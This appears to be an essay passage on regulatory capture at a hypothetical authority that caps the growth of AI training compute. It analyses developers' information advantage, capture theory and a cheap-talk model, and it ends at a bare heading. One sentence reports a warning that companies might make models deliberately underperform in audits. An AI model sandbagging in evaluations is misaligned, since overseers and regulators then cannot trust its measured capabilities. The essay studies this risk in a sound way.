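# Regulatory capture and information dependence in a body that sets AI compute allowances

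## What a compute growth authority would decide and what it would need to know

A compute growth authority would be a public body that decides how fast the computing power used for the most capable AI models may grow each year. No country has one, but several proposals for slowing AI development come close to one, and a bill now before the US Congress would give a cabinet secretary a related power.

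The authority would limit a handful of companies that hold most of the facts it would need to set the limit, employ many of the people who can interpret those facts, and might end up funding it. This raises the old problem of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry bends regulation towards its own interest and away from the public's. How likely capture would be depends a good deal on what exactly the authority would have to decide.

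### Training compute, efficiency and effective compute

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The authority would limit compute growth at the companies that train frontier models, the most capable models of the day.

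Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It rises as researchers find better model designs, data and training procedures. If last year's methods needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score and this year's need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, efficiency has tripled.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP using methods three times as efficient as the base year's has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It should produce about the same result as a run three times as large using the base year's methods.

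A limit on FLOP alone does not stop capability from growing. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, a rate that compounds to nearly a hundredfold over five years. He concedes that if frontier models followed the same path, a fixed limit on computation would not stay useful for long.

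### The closest proposals

The closest proposal in the literature to a growth allowance is *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 post on the online forum LessWrong. It calls on all nations and organisations to keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) a year from 2020 to 2050. The largest permitted run would then grow by a factor of about 1.58 a year, doubling every 18 months. The post put actual growth at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such trends, estimated in 2024 that frontier training runs were growing by a factor of four to five a year.

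The post is modeled on the 2°C target in the Paris climate agreement. It offers a number for people to rally around and deliberately leaves open which policy should achieve it, so it doesn't propose an authority. But it still faces two decisions that an authority would have to make.

The authority would have to decide where the cap starts. The post fixes it at 10²⁴ FLOP for 2022, which allows about 6.3 × 10²⁴ in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and on this schedule nobody could have trained a model with that much compute until 2029. A commenter objected that companies without a GPT-4 of their own would be agreeing to second-class status for six years. The author chose a past date because, if the cap started from wherever things stood on the day of the agreement, anyone who wanted a looser cap would gain by stalling. So the choice of baseline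 favours some developers over others even before anyone discusses a growth rate.

The authority would also have to decide what to count. The post suggests an "effective training footprint", which multiplies a model's FLOP by the gain from any major algorithmic innovation behind it. This makes the limit much stricter than it looks. If efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year, as in Aguirre's image-recognition example, and all of that gain counted, the physical size of the largest run would have to shrink by more than a third every year (1.58 divided by 2.5 is 0.63). However, only "major" innovations count, and the post does not specify who decides which ones are major. In the comments, a reader suggested tracking progress with a basket of benchmarks. The author replied that one might limit compute directly and use the basket to adjust the limit, much as economists measure inflation. The reader later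 pointed out that developers could branch out into problems that the basket did not yet cover.

Aguirre proposes fixed caps on compute rather than the growth rate proposed in the LessWrong post. He would start with a hard limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute going into any model's output, which was more than any developer had used when he wrote, and add a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on a model's operating speed. Developers would have to report their totals to a regulator for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, at first in good-faith quarterly estimates and later with cryptographic proof. Both caps are "adjustable as appropriate", so the regulator could in effect still set a growth rate. If it raised the first cap from 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP over a year, it would be allowing compute to double that year. And since Aguirre expects that better algorithms may force the caps down, his regulator would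 need to know how fast algorithms are improving.

A third approach limits the share of a developer's compute that can go into training runs, rather than the size of the runs. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group, includes this among several options for US regulation. Developers would have to spend at least, say, 70% of their compute on running existing models for outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they must publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the shares. The government would measure the capability of frontier models, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, and tighten or loosen the minimums accordingly.

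If a developer triples its stock of chips, a fixed 5% share of that stock triples too. Only the adjustment can slow this growth, and the adjustment depends on the capability measurements.

AI Futures Project expects that officials would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, partly because developers know much more about the work, so it would have auditors check that the work is published. Ideally, it would replace compute shares with a cap on each developer's estimated risk of catastrophe. But it expects developers to press the assessors to find their models safe, and it thinks bribery over compute shares would be easier to catch, because a share is closer to a matter of fact than a risk estimate is. Much of the case for regulating compute is that people can count it, even though it is a crude proxy for danger.

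### What the bills in Congress limit

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House version generally covers systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, and the new secretary would adjust that threshold every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules.

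During the pause, the threshold would cap training compute. Afterwards it would only determine which systems need permission. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment. The bill sets no growth allowance, but the yearly adjustment to the threshold is similar to one. If the secretary raised the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, the department would lose control over every system in between, so the affected developers would have a strong reason to supply arguments for raising it.

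The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Other bills use compute differently or not at all. S. 2938 defines an advanced system as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation, the Secretary of Energy could propose another definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The secretary in the Sanders-Casar bill would have much more discretion. An earlier Sanders bill, S. 4214, would limit the supply of computing power by halting the construction of large AI data centres until Congress passes safety legislation. Two further House proposals, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on shutdown capabilities and independent audits, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill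 to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). None of these bills would have an official decide each year how much larger the largest training run may become.

### An invented example

Suppose that a law did create such an official. The numbers that follow are invented, and no proposal uses them.

The law tells the authority to let the effective compute of the largest training run grow by a factor of E each year. The authority estimates that algorithmic efficiency will grow by a factor of a over the same year. Write g for the growth allowance, the factor by which the largest permitted run may grow in physical FLOP. Effective compute is the product of training compute and efficiency, so the growth factors multiply as well: E = g × a. The authority knows E, estimates a, and solves for the allowance:

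**g = E / a**

Suppose the target E is 6. If the authority estimates that efficiency will triple, then g = 6/3 = 2, and a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP rises to 2 × 10²⁶. If it estimates that efficiency will grow sixfold, then g = 6/6 = 1, and the cap stays at 10²⁶ because better methods alone would meet the target. If the estimate is above 6, the cap has to fall.

E is a policy choice, so legislators can debate it in public and newspapers can report when it goes up. The estimate a is a technical forecast for the coming year, which past measurements cannot settle. A developer that wants a larger training run can therefore avoid the public argument over E and instead persuade a few specialists that a is 3 and not 6. If the true figure is higher than 3, effective compute will exceed the target even though no one has broken a rule.

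Some arguments for a larger allowance are not self-serving. One commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* pointed out that if training runs grow no faster than the world's computing hardware, there will still be a large stock of chips that someone could suddenly use to train a far bigger model. Developers could make this same argument to the authority either in good faith or because it suits them.

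### Four facts and who holds them

To apply the formula, the authority would need two kinds of facts: those about a and whether developers comply with the cap, and those that help it decide what E should be.

Compliance depends on how much compute each developer has used. Developers have the complete records, while the firms that make the chips and run the data centres have some of the information. Aguirre thinks that checking a compute limit would require cooperation from only a handful of large companies. He also describes chips that could certify how much computation went into a model. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report on their large training runs, though in less detail than he would like. Even so, compute use is the easiest of the four facts for an outsider to establish, because large training runs need large amounts of hardware.

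Efficiency gains leave no comparable physical trace. Estimating a requires knowing how much compute the old and new methods each need to reach the same performance, and which new methods are about to come into use. Developers hold that information in their experiment records and unpublished code. Outside researchers can work from published methods and released models, but these may lag behind what developers do internally. Developers have commercial reasons to keep the information private. Even AI Futures Project, which wants safety research published by default, would let companies withhold code that reveals a model's architecture.

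The capability of unreleased models matters for both inputs. A model that performs far better than expected from its training compute is evidence that efficiency has jumped, and a dangerous model is a reason to lower E. Developers run the internal tests and hold the results. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a process for developers to share models with the government before release, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that the process is voluntary. Government testers, including those at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, therefore depend largely on what developers agree to show them. AI Futures Project warns that a company might deliberately make its models underperform in audits, though it expects that auditors could usually detect this.

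Finally, the authority would need to know how well developers monitor their models, contain them during tests and protect them from theft. These safeguards do not appear in g = E/a, but they affect how large an E is tolerable. Developers again know the most about them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has received some of this information from several companies for its Frontier Risk Report, and has had access at Anthropic similar to an employee's. The companies provided both the information and the access voluntarily. According to Scripps News, the Sanders-Casar bill would instead require developers to open their systems, staff and facilities to the regulator.

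### Data, staff and money

A legal right of access to developers' data would partly solve the authority's information problem, but the authority would still depend on developers to design the records and choose which tests to run.

The authority would need staff who can tell from a developer's experiments whether efficiency has tripled or grown sixfold. Such people have probably trained large models, and most of the places where they could have learned to do so are the developers themselves. The Sanders-Casar bill would add time pressure, because its pause lasts until the department is fully staffed. Developers that want the pause to end would want those posts filled quickly, and many of the obvious candidates would be their own employees.

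The authority could rely less on developers' data by running its own tests, and less on their former employees by training its own experts. Both cost money, and testing frontier models also takes a lot of computing power. If the legislature does not provide the money, the most likely alternative is a fee on the developers, which would make the authority's budget depend on the companies whose growth it limits.

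## What counts as regulatory capture

An authority could rely on developers for data, staff and money and still set a sound allowance. Whether it would count as captured depends on the definition of capture, which is disputed. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* explains that some people use the term for policy that generally favours the wealthy, while others use it for a bias towards the particular firms an agency regulates. Some treat capture as a condition that an agency either has or lacks, and others as a matter of degree.

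Economists have built most of the formal accounts. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews them with an emphasis on public utilities. It covers the tradition George Stigler started, which explains who gets favourable regulation, and models of how influence works inside an agency. Those models deal with what the regulator knows that politicians don't, the jobs firms can offer, the information lobbyists bring and the pressure they apply.

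### Regulation as something an industry acquires

George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for [their] benefit". He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but people have associated him with it ever since.

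Stigler starts from the state's power to coerce, which firms lack. An industry with political influence does better to ask the state to keep new firms out than to ask for cash, because cash would attract new firms that would share it. One of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US agency that licensed airlines, which had not let a new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938. Voters put up with such arrangements because they can't hold a referendum on each one, and Stigler thought an informed public vote would have rejected many of them.

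Stigler also tried to measure industry influence. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. He found that the limits were looser in states where trucks threatened the railroads less because rail hauls were long. But they were also looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. Together, these factors explained about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks. The railroads' interests mattered, but so did the condition of the roads, which was a legitimate public reason to limit weight.

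Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that Stigler's method, which works out what a regulation was for by looking at who gained from it, makes capture far too easy to find. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that all regulation moves income around, so anyone looking for winners will find some. This weakness matters for compute because any cap on training compute is likely to help some developers relative to others, whatever its purpose.

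### Paying a regulator to keep quiet

In Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's (1991) model of capture, a regulated firm knows its own costs, the legislature doesn't, and the agency sometimes finds proof of them. If the costs are low, the firm wants to keep the legislature from finding out, because an uninformed legislature will give it more generous terms than it needs. The agency cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it has found. The firm will offer the agency up to the amount it stands to gain from this, either in cash or in another form, such as the prospect of a good job.

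The invented authority from the previous section, with its target E of 6, could face the same temptation. Suppose its staff find experiment records proving that algorithmic efficiency will grow sixfold this year, so the cap has to stay at 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose also that the law tells the authority to assume a tripling whenever it has no proof. If the staff lose the records and say nothing, the cap doubles and the developer gains another 10²⁶ FLOP.

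In the model, the legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for the proof it produces, or by changing the terms so that withholding proof is worth less. The second remedy is easy to apply to compute. The law could require the authority to assume sixfold growth in efficiency unless someone proves the figure is lower. A developer would then gain nothing by hiding the records, and would have to bring evidence if it wanted a larger run. However, if efficiency is only tripling and nobody can prove it, the cap will be tighter than the legislature intended.

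### Cultural capture

Regulators can also favour an industry without getting anything in return. James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) opens with a 1992 lawsuit in which a Californian sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the main federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant that Citibank had to follow only the law of South Dakota, where it had based its credit card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

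Kwak places this among many decisions in which federal agencies gave the financial sector what it wanted in the two decades around the 2008 crisis. He doubts that self-interest explains them all, since many officials seem to have believed that deregulation was good for the public. He suggests that regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social circle. He distinguishes this from what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture, in which interest groups overwhelm an agency with complex submissions. At a compute authority, staff who admired a laboratory's researchers and met them at conferences might trust their efficiency forecast more than the same forecast from a stranger.

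This is plausible but difficult to prove. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that regulatory decisions always have many causes and that data on social ties are scarce. It is also hard to show that the policies went against the public interest, given what people could have known at the time. Freeing banks from fifty different sets of state rules on fees might have made credit cheaper, and a reasonable decision can still turn out badly. Similarly, if a model trained under a generous compute allowance did serious harm, that alone would not show that the allowance was unreasonable when the authority set it.

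### What an accuser has to show

Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". On their account, anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

- state what the public interest is, in a form that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
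- show that the industry deliberately acted to bring this about, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

A compute authority might be easier to judge on the first two points than most regulators. If the law sets E at 6 and the authority's allowances keep producing twelvefold growth in effective compute, the gap is visible, provided that someone can measure efficiency after the fact. If the law required only "a safe pace", a departure from it would be much harder to show.

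Most accusations fail on the third point. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested observer expected the commission to do. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to a proven American case, but they find the evidence of the industry's intent and action incomplete even there.

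They accept that such a strict standard may miss some real capture. The legal scholar Lawrence Baxter uses a looser one, which defines capture as "heavily disproportionate influence" by one interest group, to the improper disadvantage of others whom the rules should also serve. His standard doesn't require proof of intent. The strict standard seems better for accusing an existing agency, because the accusation is serious and easy to make. Baxter's is more useful for designing an authority, because the designer can limit disproportionate influence without waiting for proof that anyone meant harm.

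Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced both it and the agency. Suppose that efficiency grows sixfold each year and that, without the authority, developers would make their largest runs 4.5 times bigger each year, in line with Epoch AI's 2024 estimate. Effective compute would then grow by a factor of 27. An authority that wrongly assumed efficiency would only triple would allow effective compute to grow by a factor of 12, which is double its target of 6 but less than half the growth without it. If developers had deliberately caused this error, and if slower growth is worth the costs of the authority, the capture would be weak. It would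 make sense to repair the authority rather than abolish it, since abolishing it would make growth even faster.

### How experts expect capture to happen in AI

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked AI policy experts in government, research and civil society how industry was influencing American policy on general-purpose AI. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, including one with a group, and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops such models. They showed the experts a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most. The final list has 15 channels, and the table gives the six that experts named most often. The examples in the last column are invented.

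| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example at a compute authority |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering attention towards certain problems, measures or solutions | 15 | Developers persuade staff to measure efficiency on the tests where it has risen least |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, hearings | 13 | Lobbyists meet officials before each yearly decision |
| Academic capture: influence through researchers | 10 | Outside experts on efficiency need developers' computing power for their own work |
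| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 | A developer hands over only the experiments that show slow progress |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Staff defer to a famous researcher's forecast |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles attack a tight cap |

The other nine channels are procedural obstruction, donations and gifts, private threats, the revolving door, information overload, shared group identity, personal networks, influence over private auditors and standards bodies, and public relations. Four experts thought donations and gifts were already important. Nobody said companies were using threats.

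These counts record expert opinion and don't show that any channel changed a policy. The sample was small and partly chosen for convenience, and the United States had no general-purpose AI rules in force at the time, so the experts were mostly describing attempts to shape future laws. Still, two of the four most frequently named channels concern the information and ideas that reach officials, where the compute authority would be most vulnerable. One expert complained that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else. A dispute over whether efficiency has tripled or grown sixfold would be entirely technical, so companies would have the same advantage.

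Most of the experts did not think the AI industry had captured American policy. They worried about the future, and the majority worried about weak rules or none at all. Only three talked about companies using regulation to hold back competitors.

### Loose caps and caps that protect incumbents

Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of rules "corrosive capture". Stigler was mainly concerned with entry-barrier capture, in which regulation shields established firms from new ones. A compute authority could suffer from either, and the signs would differ.

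Corrosive capture would produce a cap that is too loose. Developers could get one by securing a low estimate of efficiency growth, a high starting point or a narrow definition of training compute. Some of the experts that Wei and colleagues interviewed described a partial precedent in Europe, where industry tried to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. In the extreme case the cap would not bind at all. For example, an allowance of 4 would restrain nobody if developers had only enough chips and money to triple their largest runs in a year. The public would see an official limit and might suppose that someone was in control, much as Olney expected would happen with the railroad commission.

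A cap that protects incumbents could be strict. Suppose developer A's largest run took 10²⁶ FLOP, developer B's took 10²⁵, and a newcomer has trained nothing. If the authority sets a single ceiling of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, B and the newcomer can catch up with A as soon as they have the money and skill. If it instead sets allowances in proportion to past compute, so that each developer can double its own largest run, A can go to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and B to 2 × 10²⁵, but the newcomer gets no allowance. Both rules let the largest run double, but under the second, B can never close the tenfold gap while the rule lasts.

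A respectable argument for the second rule is that fewer companies at the frontier are easier to monitor. Company A can make this argument whether or not it believes it, so this kind of capture is difficult to diagnose.

The closest precedent for compute allowances in Stigler's article is the oil import quota system, under which the US government rationed imports among refiners. In the second half of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil input, and the largest received 3.8%. A regulator therefore doesn't have to allocate by past size. Stigler attributed the pattern to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market, but he was describing industries with many firms, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. The government also gave the quotas away, though it could have auctioned them. An auction of compute allowances would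 at least let newcomers buy them, though only very rich newcomers could afford to.

Rules can also favour large firms without any capture. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports economist Sam Peltzman's observation that drug-safety requirements cost small innovators proportionally more than large companies, and that the 2010 US banking reforms drove many small banks out of business. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) considers the danger so widespread that he would avoid most technology-specific rules and rely on long-standing law such as liability for harm. He argues that a few large firms get the benefits of bad rules and organise to obtain them, while the costs are spread over everyone else. But Carpenter and Moss point out that industries can also obtain deregulation at the public's expense, so having no authority would not remove the companies'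 influence.

One expert in Wei and colleagues' study thought that worrying about barriers to entry made little sense when a single training run costs a billion dollars. That seems right about paperwork, which would be a minor expense by comparison. But it doesn't apply to individual allowances, because no amount of money would let a company train a model that its allowance forbids.

Developers would also lobby differently over the two kinds of cap. Carpenter and Moss expect firms to unite more easily behind lighter regulation, which helps them all, than behind entry barriers, which help some and hurt others. If developers all wanted larger runs, they would all benefit from a low estimate of efficiency growth, and none would have much reason to correct it. But they would disagree about how to divide the allowances, and a developer that stood to lose would have good reason to expose flaws in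 its rivals' arguments. An overly loose cap is therefore the more likely of the two to go unnoticed.

### The cartel charge

The fear that regulation would protect incumbents became a public dispute in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that the major AI companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work inside their offices. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, replied, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." He described a regulatory framework chosen by the companies themselves as a bid for regulatory capture, and he disputed the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei had named.

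In a column for the conservative website Townhall, Erick Erickson makes the charge of regulatory capture, arguing that Amodei wants the government to mediate because competitors could not otherwise lawfully discuss how fast each will move. He also argues that large companies can easily afford audits while startups cannot, and that an approval process based on model size would shield Anthropic from competitors, especially Meta with its open models. Erickson says that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column. It is therefore better read as a statement of the charge than as evidence for it.

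Some critics of the companies accept only part of this. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that many of the safety views are "very genuinely held", but warns against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that the call to slow down came just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting American ones. She thinks the companies have both safety concerns and commercial anxieties. Von Thun favors public rules, such as those in the EU's AI Act, so that the companies don't decide for themselves what is safe or who may compete.

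Even companies with no wish to form a cartel would have a reason to involve the government. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AI companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information with each other, so they need a government or private body as an intermediary. However, Ball is discussing the exchange of safety research, and an agreement on how fast to develop products is closer to a cartel's agreement to restrict output.

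A public authority would make the decision instead of the companies, but that alone wouldn't answer Sacks's objection. The Civil Aeronautics Board was a public authority too, and it kept new trunk airlines out for decades. Whether the objection holds depends on whether the authority would set one ceiling for everyone or individual allowances, and whether a newcomer could get an allowance.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the charge of capture is still a prediction, because no growth cap exists and so no policy has moved away from the public interest. A commercial motive isn't proof of capture either. If slower growth is good for the public, it is still good when Anthropic profits from it. Wei and colleagues noted in 2024 that some companies' accusations of regulatory capture also seemed to serve their own interests, and a developer that is behind has an obvious reason to oppose a rule that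 would keep it behind.

### Three cases

Suppose a developer tells the authority that efficiency will triple. The authority has no estimate of its own, so it adopts the figure, and efficiency does triple. This is information dependence without capture, because policy has not moved away from the public interest. Wei and colleagues consider some industry input unavoidable and desirable. In a model from *Regulatory capture and quality* (2017), an interest group produces more information when it has some chance of swaying an official, so making officials completely immune to influence is not always best.

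If efficiency in fact grows sixfold and the developer made an honest mistake, the result is error rather than capture. Inefficient rules do not amount to capture by themselves, as an article in ProMarket notes. It is capture if the developer knew the true figure and misled the authority year after year. These cases all look the same from the outside, because in each one the authority adopts a developer's number. The evidence that distinguishes them is in the developer's own records.

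In another case, the authority's staff sincerely share the developers' outlook. They believe that fast progress is good and the risks are manageable, and they choose low efficiency estimates whenever the evidence is unclear. Kwak would suspect cultural capture, though he wrote in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that the hard part was telling it apart from "plain old ideology". Carpenter and Moss would ask whether the outlook harms the public and whether the developers deliberately cultivated it. If the resulting caps are too loose, this is error if the staff formed their views independently, but capture if developers instilled those views to get looser caps, for example through fellowships and invitations. The cap is equally loose in both situations, so it is worth having a safeguard, such as a second team with different views that also estimates efficiency.

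Finally, suppose a president openly loosens the cap by raising E from 6 to 10, perhaps out of fear of falling behind China. If the law allows it, this is political control. It may be a terrible decision, but voters can see who made it. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by elected officials is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency acting on its own, because voters have had repeated chances to approve or reject it.

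But developers may be behind the order. Wei and colleagues include White House offices among the possible targets of industry influence. If developers obtained the order by lobbying and it harms the public, they have captured the president's policy, and no rule about the independence of the authority's staff would have prevented it. A president could also leave E at 6 and order the authority to assume that efficiency will triple when its evidence points to sixfold growth. Without industry involvement, this is still political control, but voters would have a hard time noticing it because effective compute would grow twelvefold while the official target stayed at 6.

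## Relying on developers' own capability data

Even an authority with honest staff, a clear target and no pressure from the president would need evidence to estimate *a*, the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. Developers hold most of that evidence, so they would send the authority test results, experiment records and forecasts. The cap could still be too loose even if everything they sent were true.

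Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, concluded that effective compute and a model's abilities are better guides to risk than training compute. But both are much harder to measure than training compute, which compute providers can verify without giving away trade secrets.

Compute alone may also be a less reliable guide to a model's abilities than it used to be. When models improved mainly because training runs got larger, a regulator could roughly predict a new model's abilities from the compute and data used to train it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that such predictions were becoming less reliable because developers were getting more of their gains from other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. If he is right, a regulator would need more of the information that only developers have.

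### What a developer can credibly say

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) works out how much such messages can convey when the sender knows more than the decision-maker and wants a slightly different outcome. Wolitzky's MIT lecture notes, *Cheap Talk* (2024), present a simple version that fits the authority's situation well.

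In a simple model, the possible allowances lie on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 keeps the current cap and 1 doubles it. The right allowance, x, is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. Only the developer knows x. The authority wants to set the allowance at x, while the developer wants x + b, where b is the developer's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the allowance that is set and the one it wanted.

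Suppose b is 0.1 and the right allowance is 0.4, so the developer wants 0.5. If the authority believed every report, the developer would report 0.5. The authority could subtract 0.1 from every report, but then the developer would report 0.6. No exact figure is believable, because the developer can always gain by adding a little.

A vague report can be believable. Let the developer say only "low" or "high", with a dividing line at t. After "low", the authority knows that x is somewhere between 0 and t, so it picks the middle, t/2. After "high", it picks (1 + t)/2. The developer will use the two words honestly only if, when x is exactly at the dividing line, it doesn't mind which allowance it gets. The allowance it wants, t + b, must then lie halfway between the two on offer:

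**t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b**

With b at 0.1, the line between "low" and "high" falls at 0.3. A report of "low" produces an allowance of 0.15, and a report of "high" produces 0.65. When x is 0.3, the developer wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. It prefers 0.15 when x is lower and 0.65 when x is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

A third message would not work, because in this version of the model each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.4 here. Three ranges would need a total width of more than 1.2, and the scale is only 1 long. If b is 0.25 or more, t falls to zero and even two messages do not work, so the authority learns nothing and sets 0.5 every time.

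So a fairly small conflict of interest removes most of the detail from the developer's report. If the cap should grow by 31%, the developer says "high" and the authority allows 65%. If it should grow by 29%, the developer says "low" and the authority allows 15%. Listening still helps the authority, because its average squared error falls from about 0.083 with no message to about 0.031 with two possible messages. More meetings would hardly help. Wolitzky describes a procedure with two rounds of talk and a lottery in between, but at this level of bias it reduces the error only from 0.031 to 0.030.

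In this model the average allowance is 0.5, the same as the average of the right allowances, so the errors cancel out on average. The developer's bias makes the allowances less precise but doesn't loosen them on average, provided that the authority knows how large b is and discounts the reports accordingly. The cap becomes biased when the authority takes the reports at face value. A law could easily force it to do so, for example by requiring it to use the developers' reported a in the formula g = E/a without adjustment.

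Relying on the developer may still be the lesser evil. If the authority can commit to a rule in advance, the best one in Wolitzky's version is to let the developer choose any allowance up to 1 − b, or 0.9 here, where b is how much more the developer wants than it should have. The developer usually takes 0.1 too much, but the allowance follows the facts, and the average squared error falls to about 0.009. To an outsider this would look like capture. It works only because b is small. Once b reaches 0.5, the best rule is to ignore the developer and fix the allowance at 0.5.

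Nobody has measured b, the gap between the size of run a developer wants and the size that is best for the public, for frontier developers. A company racing its rivals might want a run far larger than is good for the public, or simply the largest it can get. In the second case, its statements about the right level carry no information. Using squared error also favors the loose rule too much, because it treats a cap that is too loose as no worse than one that is too tight. Anyone who supports a cap because they fear a catastrophe would consider the loose cap worse.

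A developer that always wants more compute may still be believable when it makes comparisons. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller with two goods wants to sell either one. The seller can honestly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an authority might learn more by asking which of two research programmes produced the larger efficiency gain than by asking how large the gains were. But the authority can trust the answer only while the developer doesn't care which programme it names, and Wolitzky doubts that such arrangements would survive even a slight preference for one answer.

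### How a wrong estimate compounds

In the running example, developers report that efficiency tripled when it actually grew sixfold, so the cap doubles in a year when it should have stayed at 10²⁶ FLOP. If this happens three years in a row, the cap reaches 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eight times what the legislature intended, and effective compute grows by a factor of 1,728 (12 × 12 × 12) instead of the target of 216.

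The authority could correct the error once it noticed, but only with a painful cut. After one bad year, returning to the planned path would mean halving the cap. After three, it would mean reducing the cap to an eighth, far below the compute developers had already used and bought chips for. The models trained in the meantime would still exist. Developers could reasonably argue for starting from the current cap instead, and if the authority agreed, the error would become permanent.

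This matters more because outside researchers disagree about the true figure. Published estimates of how much algorithmic efficiency grows each year include a factor of about 3, a factor of about 6, and a factor of 16 to 60. The table shows what each would imply for a cap that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP with a target E of 6.

| Estimated efficiency growth per year | Growth allowance | Cap after one year (FLOP) | Cap after three years (FLOP) |
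|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| 6 | 1 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 16 | 0.375 | 3.75 × 10²⁵ | about 5.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 | 0.1 | 10²⁵ | 10²³ |

After three years, the highest of these caps is 8,000 times the lowest. If the authority assumed a value of 3 when the true value was 16, the cap would be about 150 times too high.

Estimates can differ this much partly because "efficiency" can refer to several quantities. A researcher can count only improvements to the main training run, or also include everything a developer does to the model afterwards. The figure can describe progress at the frontier, or how quickly cheaper models catch up with last year's best. It also depends on which tests define "the same performance". A legislature that set E at 6 without specifying these choices would leave much of the rule undecided, and a developer that wanted a larger run could truthfully cite the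 lowest published figure.

### Moving the figures without lying

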